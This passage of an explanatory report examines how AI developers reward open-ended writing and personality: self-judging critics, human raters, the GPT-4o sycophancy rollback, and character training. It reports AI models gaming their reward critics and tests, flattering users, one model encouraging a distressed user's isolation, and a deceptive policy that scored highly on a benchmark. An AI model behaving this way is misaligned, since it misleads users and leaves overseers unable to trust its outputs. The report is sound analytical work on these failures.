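1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains the model on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so that it starts out as a competent critic.
2. The model writes several answers to a request, such as a request for a story.
3. Acting as the critic, the same model compares the answers in pairs and ranks them. It uses rubrics that express Moonshot's general values, rules against known tricks, and criteria that the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of request.
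4. Training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.
5. Meanwhile, the critic keeps learning from tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot expects this to sharpen its judgment of subjective work as well.

The loop runs without human verdicts but depends on earlier human work. At least some of the preference data in step 1 presumably recorded people's choices. Staff wrote criteria, and Moonshot added hand-selected examples of good answers to the training. People have only partial control because the critic may weigh most of the rubrics against its own learned tendencies.

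Step 5 is the most doubtful. Practice on mathematics may make a critic more careful, but *Beyond Correctness* found almost no correlation between judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy on creative writing.

Two of Moonshot's rules are meant to stop the model from tricking the critic. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question. The other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good, which the model could otherwise use to persuade the critic. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may also make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalize hedging and reward a single clear answer. A critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would make this problem worse, and people had to identify it.

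Moonshot's training formula shows how the critic's preferences build up. For K answers to one request, training minimizes

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2,$$

where rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and τ controls how far the model moves. Each term is zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of exp((rᵢ − r̄)/τ). This resembles the exponential weighting described earlier, but it applies again in every round. Suppose the critic gives wistful endings 0.1 more than other endings, and τ is 1. If every round of training reached its target, the odds of a wistful ending would rise by about 10.5% per round. An ending that started at 2% of stories would reach 29% after 30 rounds. These numbers are only illustrative, but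 they show why a self-judging model needs someone outside the loop to read its stories.

Moonshot has since extended generative reward models to coding and search agents. It switches between several rubrics so that the model being trained can't easily exploit any one of them.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, kept more kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of programmed rules, trained reward models and generative reward models. In Zhipu's experience, trained reward models give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier to hack. The company uses the mixture to reduce errors, make replies more empathetic and natural, and improve quality on tasks such as writing and role-play.

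Zhipu also had experts write answers for the model to learn from, because it had noticed that training only on model-written text led to verbose, formulaic prose. This is a developer's observation rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the evidence that many judges favor model prose. Experts can supply examples of good writing that a model judge with this bias cannot.

A smaller team can avoid collecting human labels by reusing judgments that others have collected. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) scores open-ended answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model already trained on other people's preference data. The recipe takes its prompts from HH, Anthropic's early preference dataset, but does not use the human choices in HH when training the policy.

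*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls an evaluator "human-grounded" if it turns human judgments or criteria into something that can score many new outputs. Kimi K2's critic clearly fits this definition, and DeepSeek-V4's probably does too. Both developers have greatly reduced the number of new human judgments they need, but neither has shown that a model can learn taste without any.

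### How the developers checked the writing

DeepSeek compared its finished model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered the best outside model for Chinese writing. DeepSeek reports that its model won 77.5% of comparisons on writing quality and 60.0% on following instructions across 2,837 creative requests. On 3,170 everyday and business requests, it won 62.7% and lost 34.1%.

DeepSeek labels these results an internal evaluation without stating whether people or models made the comparisons. If a DeepSeek model made them, a preference for its own style could explain part of the lead. But the results differ between types of writing, and an indiscriminate judge might have missed those differences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro won on quality in 81% of fiction requests but only 53% of requests for song lyrics. On lyrics, it also followed instructions worse than Gemini in nearly three-quarters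 of cases.

On 196 especially demanding writing requests, Claude Opus 4.5 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro 102 to 90, with four ties. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, though DeepSeek treats it as an advantage for Claude.

DeepSeek used human annotators to judge its model on office work because, it said, automated metrics "usually fall short" on open-ended work. The annotators compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output with Claude Opus 4.6's on 30 professional tasks, such as drafting a marketing proposal, without knowing which model had produced which. DeepSeek-V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time. With only 30 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45% to 80%, if each task counts once.

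DeepSeek uses a model to score open-ended answers throughout training but had people judge 30 finished tasks. Training needs a huge number of cheap scores and can tolerate many small errors, whereas a final comparison needs only a few verdicts, but they have to be believable. DeepSeek also asked people about coding, even though programs can do much of the checking there. Of 85 employees who had used the model for their own work, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. They also complained that it misread vague requests, which is hard for a test suite to catch.

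Moonshot also reports a mixture of evidence on Kimi K2. On the model-judged benchmark Arena-Hard, K2 scored 85.0% on creative writing and Claude Opus 4 scored 68.5%. By itself this is weak evidence of good writing, because the deceptive policy that Liu and colleagues trained scored even higher. K2 also won 59.6–65.4% of comparisons with three other models on Moonshot's private Chinese test, but again the company did not say who judged them.

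The best evidence about K2 is more than 3,000 blind votes by LM Arena visitors, which ranked it fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025. But the votes covered requests of every kind, so they can't show whether K2's training loop improved its stories.

Human review can also hide disagreement between reviewers. Moonshot checked its safety tests by hand and gave each test set to a single reviewer to keep the verdicts consistent. A reviewer with an unusual standard, like the psychiatrist who was strict about boundaries, would produce consistent verdicts that colleagues might reject.

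### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI still pays people to read and rate ordinary conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors work on one such project. Cox had seen instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and real user prompts.

A contractor reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, and summarizes what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. One guide asks for replies that are accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Flattery is a sensitive subject for OpenAI because of its GPT-4o model, which the next section discusses. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review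 to improve its models.

The second step matters because a reply can be good only in relation to what someone wanted. A user who writes "be honest, is this poem any good?" may want a critique, or encouragement before reading it at a wedding that afternoon. The contractor has to decide which before rating the replies. Sometimes the screen also shows a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which helps, but the contractor is still guessing, and a model judge could also guess from the same information.

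Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose the best reply. People who rate answers to their own questions may reward flattery because it is aimed at them. A contractor rating the same conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but also knows less about what would help the user.

Moonshot and OpenAI have tackled flattery in different ways. A model judge can easily enforce Moonshot's rule against opening with praise, but the rule doesn't catch a reply that endorses a terrible business plan without complimenting the user first. Another Moonshot rubric penalizes unwarranted flattery more generally, but the critic has to recognize flattery to apply it. Human raters can miss it too. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that enter preference data because of people's own weaknesses, often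 in ways that the writers of the instructions didn't anticipate. OpenAI does tell contractors in its guides to look for sycophancy.

Human review also risks exposing users' private information to contractors, whereas a model judge would score the conversations without a person reading them. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information from conversations, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents private.

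### When a "human" label comes from a model

Some ratings that companies buy from people may come from AI. For a follow-up article, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

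A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

The arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer draft A to draft B, and a fraction f of the workforce always votes against its own preference. Draft A's share of the votes is

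$$0.6(1-f)+0.4f,$$

which stays above one half unless more than half of the workforce are saboteurs. Random voting weakens A's lead but can't reverse it on average. With one rater per pair, a saboteur does spoil individual labels, but a reward model fitted to many labels should still learn the right order.

Contractors who secretly copy a model's verdicts can do more damage than the sabotage, because copying adds a shared bias while the sabotage acts mostly as noise. If the model always picks draft B and a fraction f of raters copy it, A's share falls to 0.6(1 − f), and B wins once more than one in six raters copy. A developer that pays for human labels to avoid the biases of model judges may therefore get some of those biases anyway.

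Copied verdicts would also make model judges look better in agreement tests. Suppose a judge agrees with real raters on 65% of pairs and with another model on 85%. If a model secretly made 20% of the "human" choices, the judge's measured agreement would be

$$0.8\times 65\%+0.2\times 85\%=69\%.$$

A developer could mistake those extra four points for evidence that it needs fewer people.

Nobody has published the share of copied ratings, and some AI use may be less harmful than these examples. For instance, a contractor might choose a reply honestly and ask a model only to write the critique, which would make the written feedback worse but leave the choice unaffected.

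The harmless case may be easier to detect. OpenAI projects employ people to review other contractors' work, and Cox reports that they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell contractors which signs they found. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A copied choice between two replies includes no text to check, so a contractor who waits a few minutes before clicking would be very hard to catch.

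Developers could instead use the known errors of model judges by including a few pairs on which models and people reliably disagree, such as a good joke and a punchline from another prompt. They could then check which raters make the same choices as the models. One such choice might only reflect unusual taste, but a long run of them would justify a closer look.

### What a disclosure can prove

The disclosures cover different parts of the process, so they don't contradict each other as much as they first appear to:

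| Model | What scores open-ended answers in training | Human contribution that is public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself, using rubrics | A minimal set of annotations; blind raters for 30 office tasks |
| Kimi K2 | The policy itself, by pairwise comparison | Staff-written criteria; hand-selected examples; votes on LM Arena |
| GLM-5 | Rules, reward models and generative reward models | Answers written by experts |
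| Rufus-Air | A public reward model | Older preference data, reused through the reward model |
| ChatGPT | Mix unknown | Contractors who rate and critique replies |

OpenAI could use its contractors' ratings to train a reward model, to correct a model judge, or to compare two versions before release. Each use would have different implications for how far models can replace people. If the ratings mainly served to correct a judge, for example, that judge might already be scoring nearly all of the training data.

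According to Lambert, the balance between human and model-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because the standard terms of companies that sell such data often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with it. The largest recent releases of human preference data come from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

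OpenAI keeps paying raters even though it has strong model judges of its own and would save money by relying on them alone, which suggests that it finds the raters worth the money. But they may not have to improve the models much to be worth it. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and even a much larger sum would be minor for a company that spends billions on computing. A slight improvement in tone, or some protection against another embarrassing release, could justify the expense.

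Paying for labels doesn't show that they were used to train a model. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data go unused. Deliveries arrive weekly over perhaps six weeks, buyers discard much of the early material, and for a team without a working pipeline, the data may be outdated before it can use them. A company may also keep buying labels because it has already built an organization around them.

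DeepSeek built a capable model, DeepSeek-V4, without large-scale human rating of open-ended answers, so developers evidently don't need such ratings to compete. But nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the same model would have written better with them. Comparing it with Gemini or Claude doesn't help, because those models also differ from it in size, data and almost everything else.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to quality for dropping human raters. Good vendors are scarce and favor large or famous customers. Lambert notes that many new teams use model feedback or public reward models simply to avoid the trouble of collecting data. Their choice shows that the substitute is good enough for their purposes.

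A developer could learn much more by changing only the source of the reward. DeepSeek could finish training two copies of the same partly trained model, one with its current method and one with a reward model fitted to a large set of new human comparisons. Readers could then compare the two without knowing which is which. Alibaba's researchers used a similar design for stories, but the reward that performed better mixed human and model labels. OpenAI could run the reverse test by training one version with its contractors' ratings and one without, then asking users some weeks later which they would rather keep.

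## Personality: evidence from deployed assistants

An assistant's personality is the tone, candor, warmth and self-presentation that stay consistent across conversations. A single reply shows very little of this. If an assistant tells a user that their plan to open a bakery looks strong, the reply could be candor or flattery, depending on whether the plan is strong. To learn which habit the assistant has, an evaluator has to see how it responds to a bad plan and whether it backs down when the user argues.

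*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the values that Anthropic's models express in 300,000 real conversations. A rater who reads only the start of a long conversation can misjudge a model. In the textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. By turn 16 the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and the model replied that it wanted that too, though its opening replies had given no reason to expect this.

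Much of the best evidence about personality therefore comes from assistants that people already use, and the best-documented failure is OpenAI's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

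OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, published on May 2, explained that the reward combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

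A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a candid one, while users' clicks score it 0.5 above. If clicks make up 10% of the reward, the flattering reply trails by 0.22. If they make up 40%, it leads by

$$0.4\times 0.5-0.6\times 0.3=0.02,$$

and training starts to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

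OpenAI ran three kinds of tests before the release. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

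A few testers felt uneasy about an update that had good metrics. The company released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers noticed a fault that the metrics missed, which is a strong argument for having people examine a model before release. But human feedback also helped cause the fault. Users gave this feedback by clicking on replies to their own messages, often presumably within seconds, while the testers talked to the model at length and knew OpenAI's written standard for its behavior. A developer could replace the clicks with a model judge while keeping the testers, who gave OpenAI its only warning.

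One episode, described in hindsight, can't show how reliable such testers are. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, but it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about those. If one update in six were bad, and testers objected to every bad update and half of the good ones, an objection would be right only 29% of the time. It might still justify a delay, since a delay does much less harm than releasing a bad update to hundreds of millions of people.

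The episode also provides little evidence about model judges. The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because none of them tested for it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models scored them.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, along with problems such as deception, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence of them is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The contractors on Project Lily could also help correct personality problems.

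### How much people reward flattery

ChatGPT's click data are private, but two analyses from 2026 examined other human votes for the same bias.

Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters, runs a continuing study called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them, then compares the models on four qualities and picks an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes collected through June 2026 from people in the United Kingdom and the United States. A language model scored features of the conversations, such as how fully the assistant achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered the user.

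Substance mattered more than surface. In some contests, the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. These outnumbered the contests won by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering by 2.49 to 1. Flattery still helped, though. Prolific reports odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature. The table converts them into the share of votes that the side with more of the feature would win in an otherwise even contest:

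| Feature | All votes pooled | After adjusting for each model's general strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 57% | 53% |
| Length | 48% | 49% |

Although 57% and 53% are close, a Bradley–Terry reward model would turn them into rewards for flattery of 0.285 and 0.113, the first about 2.5 times the second. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning described earlier, with a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the larger reward multiplies the odds of the more flattering reply by about 17, compared with about 3 for the smaller reward.

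Prolific attributes most of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation can't be right as stated, because weak models lose more often, which would make flattery look less rewarding in the pooled votes. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a model wins partly because it flatters everyone, the adjustment counts those wins as general strength and understates the reward for flattery. Both figures show that flattery wins votes, but it is unclear how much pooling exaggerates the reward.

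People also slightly favored unfounded confidence, choosing the answer with better-calibrated confidence in about 48% of otherwise even contests. Flattery may matter more as models become equally capable, since it can decide contests between answers that are equal in substance. The share of contests decided on surface qualities has risen from 6.6% toward 9%, although newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

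Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary raters have good taste. The finding about flattery serves that interest less well, which makes it somewhat more credible. Both findings depend on a model judge's ability to recognize flattery and substance, because no person scored those features.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) treats agreeing with a user as a fault only if the user's claim calls for correction, a distinction that raw measures of agreement miss. The researchers applied a model grader to three sets of human comparisons. In HH, Anthropic's early dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on LM Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries. The gap was often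 largest where the user was right, so raters were partly rewarding accuracy.

The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. The gap was 23.4 points on LM Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. On LM Arena, it roughly doubled when the stakes were high. LM Arena's visitors vote on replies to their own messages, much as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or down. The datasets also differ in their models, questions and instructions, so the cause is uncertain. But because the preference for agreeable replies varied so much between datasets, it is hard to blame human judgment in general for what happened to GPT-4o.

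Using a model as the judge does not remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies, and found ordinary virtues such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasized them had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the rubrics that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it, but a developer who wanted a kind assistant might well choose the same ones.

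Putting a user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models with no further training. This is consistent with OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A judge that scores only replies written without a user profile will not detect this increase.

### Character training

OpenAI let users' clicks help shape ChatGPT's personality. Anthropic has described a method that leaves users' and raters' verdicts out. It introduced character training with Claude 3, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) gives the steps:

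1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One begins, "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values.
3. Claude reads the traits and writes several responses to each message.
4. Claude ranks its own responses by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude.

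In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, described the process as "without any human data". That is accurate for the verdicts and the examples, which Claude supplies, but people still choose the traits and decide whether the result is acceptable. Anthropic calls constructing and adjusting the traits relatively hands-on, with researchers closely checking how each one changes the model's behavior.

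The human-written part has since grown. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is now the final authority on the character the company wants. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to it, as did several Claude models.

The researchers' checks matter because Claude ranks responses by its own idea of each trait. A response that opens with "I'll be honest with you" and then praises a bad plan might rank well for candor. If Claude consistently ranks such responses highly, training will reinforce them until someone other than Claude reads the results.

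Anthropic's description of character training includes no comparison with a model that didn't have it. Many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to. Anthropic thinks the training may be part of the reason, but adds that an engaging model doesn't necessarily have a good character. The method evidently works well enough for a widely used assistant, but it isn't known whether human ratings of character would have improved Claude.

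In *Open Character Training*, the first open implementation of character training, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models on 11 personas, including humorous, loving and sarcastic ones. They wrote about ten statements by hand for each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then trained the small model to favor the larger model's answers. Finally, they trained it further on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in its new character.

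Unlike Anthropic's recipe, theirs uses no judge to rank answers during training. The preferred answer is always the one written with the statements in view, even if it expresses the persona badly.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas lasted by having the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice and the trained model continue when the user asked for more. A classifier was then used to identify the persona. It scored 0.86–0.95 (where 1 is perfect) for fully trained models and 0.66–0.84 for models that had skipped the last stage. In 57–93% of comparisons, a judge also found the trained models more coherent than models that had only been given the statements as instructions.

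That judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model that had written the training answers, so it may have favored its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models in their evaluation may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend consulting human raters. The same training method produced a sycophantic assistant that always agrees and a malicious one that gives harmful advice, so its success shows that developers can instill the traits they choose, but not which traits they should choose.

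Having a model continue one answer is also a short test. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about larger models. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic had found that training on advice about ethical dilemmas could reduce blackmail in very different tests. The two are compatible, since some training can carry over well even if much of it doesn't.

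If character training often works only in narrow contexts, a perfect judge would not be enough. Claude writes the messages in step 2, so it could behave as intended on those but differently with a grieving user or in the fortieth turn of a conversation. Developers need to test a wider range of situations. Models can help write the tests, but they may overlook the same kinds of situation they left out of the training.

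### Whether judges notice flattery

OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before release, and a model judge is the obvious way to run such a test at scale. Several recent studies suggest that judges are fairly good at it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on yes-or-no questions about signs of sycophancy 79.0% of the time, while two people agreed 72.9% of the time. The paper illustrates the difference with a formula for noisy raters, which fits these figures if people are right 84% of the time, the judge 93%, and their errors are independent. If the judge's errors instead had a correlation of 0.3 with people's, the judge would be right only about 80% of the time, slightly less often than people.

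Other comparisons give a similar range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader that matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 replies. In *SyPS* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of open-ended answers. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, was right on 78% of 50 samples. The reported rates imply that it missed 6 of the 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones.

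Model judges did worse with tutoring. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two model judges disagreed about 530 replies from tutors, and the researchers decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 100 replies on which the judges had agreed, and reclassified 10 from acceptable to sycophantic. Individual judges therefore tended to be too lenient. Many of the difficult replies mixed reassurance with a partial correction, which can leave a student believing the original mistake. Counting a reply as sycophantic whenever either judge objected would have matched the researchers' decisions on 98% of the disagreements, but it would have missed the 10 sycophantic replies that both judges passed.

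A judge that detects flattery but measures nothing else can be a poor reward. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which a simulated user exchanges ten messages with an assistant. In the main example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The assistant should hold its position if the user just insists, but change it if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it. A model judge scores whether the assistant does this separately from whether it acknowledges the user's frustration.

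Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, which either gave in under pressure or became cold when told to put accuracy first. A judge that scored only sycophancy would have counted the cold replies as an improvement. In their study, model judges agreed with human labels (0.75–0.82) more than people agreed with each other (0.60).

The written definitions probably explain part of the judges' success, as they did for safety. The instructions in *SyPS* specify that empathy alone is not sycophancy. Without such a rule, people may not separate the two as clearly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's ratings of a chatbot's empathy and sycophancy tended to rise together. Three model raters reproduced the human pattern when comparing a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, but the researchers had deliberately made the chatbots different.

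Getting the amount of warmth right is harder than ranking replies by how much they flatter. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote responses with five levels of validation. People's trust rose and then fell as validation increased. Model judges put the levels in the right order but used the rating scale differently from people. The difference in scale would matter little in a ranking, but in training, a judge that was one level off could lead the policy to settle on a manner people find a little too cold or too fawning.

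People also respond to more than flattery. In HUMAINE, the model judge gave reasoning models top marks for helpfulness and trustworthiness, but they ranked in the bottom half of people's preferences. Prolific describes their manner as careful and clinical. Prolific's best predictors matched people's overall choices about 66% of the time, and having a language model read both conversations and choose a winner improved this by only about one percentage point. Some of the remaining mismatches may come from people's inconsistency, which Prolific has not yet measured by having them repeat their comparisons.

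In all of the sycophancy studies, the judge's instructions named the fault to look for. OpenAI's testers had no such instruction and still sensed that something had changed. To test whether a model judge can do this too, a developer could give it several hundred conversations from an old and a new version of an assistant, without naming a fault, and ask what changed and whether the new version is fit to release. Expert testers would answer the same questions after using both versions themselves. Past updates would provide cases with known outcomes, but a current judge's training data may include accounts of the GPT-4o episode, so the test should include faults that nobody has written about. It should also include many harmless updates, to measure how often the judge and the testers raise false alarms.

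## Long-term usefulness: field studies and judgments of finished work

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. An assistant can fail its user later on by producing work that turns out to be useless or by giving advice that turns out to be harmful. For example, a company may receive a complete, well-formatted market analysis that it can't use. A user may follow advice that sounded right, such as confronting a manager, and lose their job a month later.

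The flaws in the analysis are already on the page, so a rater with better judgment, whether a person or a model, could find them. But the advice has had no results yet when the rater reads it, so a person who sees only that one reply can't measure its later benefit any better than a model judge can.

### Grading professional work

OpenAI tested how well a model can judge finished work in many professions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and produces a file such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert, spending over an hour on each comparison.

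The researchers then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They recorded each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict H and the grader's verdict A is

$$1-|H-A|,$$

so a tie against a clear preference counts as half agreement. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

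The gap in accuracy is probably larger than those five points. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, the formula for noisy raters implies that an expert identifies the settled preference 82% of the time and the grader 74%.

The grader agreed with experts most often on work by the weaker models, but a grader can score well there without judging the work. If experts prefer the human's work to a weak model's 85% of the time, a grader that always picked the human's work would agree with them 85% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favor their own answers. This weakness matters because a developer most needs reliable verdicts on its newest model. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and does not consider the grader a full substitute. A grader built on a current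 model might do better.

Some unusable work has faults that are easy to find once someone has opened the files and noticed them. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which anyone could see without professional judgment. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and its win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points.

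### Code that passes its tests

Tests can grade code, so researchers can check whether this verifiable reward also measures usefulness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this question with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. The changes they considered came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which a model succeeds if its code passes the tests.

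The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and the models' approval rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates. Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

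METR's adjustment may be too generous to the models. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, METR counts 34/68, or 50%, as acceptable. This assumes that a maintainer sometimes rejects good code but never approves bad code. If maintainers also approve 20% of the bad changes, the true share of good ones is

$$\frac{0.34-0.20}{0.68-0.20}\approx 29\%.$$

On the other hand, METR warns that maintainers may have recognized some of the old human changes, which would make 68% too high.

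METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, suggests why tests miss so much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts at 18 tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, none was ready to use. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours maintainers took to do a typical task themselves. Problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. With only four passing submissions, this pattern may not be real, but if it is, training a policy only on the tests would do little to make it write documentation.

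Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this error and found it in only one of 27 problems.

The agents in METR's studies had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get feedback. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems reviewers found. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The studies also compare human judgment with automated tests, not with model judges. METR asked whether a model judge could reward the qualities that tests don't measure. A model judge should be able to assess documentation and formatting, since large projects have written rules for both. Verbose code is harder to assess, because people object to it partly on the expectation that it will be difficult to change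 later.

### Research that its reviewers rejected

Model reviewers did take part in an experiment on research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and graphics processors for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

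While writing, each agent could send drafts to a second copy of the model that saw only the document itself. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. For example, one expert objected that the traits under study seemed "hand-picked", a word the model reviewer had also used.

The model reviewer was much worse at showing which criticisms mattered. It listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Suppose a review names one fatal flaw and nine small ones, and a training reward counts them equally. A policy that fixes only the nine small flaws gets 90% of the reward for a paper that is still worthless. A developer could give the fatal flaw more weight only if someone can tell which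 flaw is fatal.

The agents also had access to three outside AI review tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A policy that can choose among judges may come to rely on the most lenient one.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the model reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The human graders also knew that a model had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study covers only two papers and five runs, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

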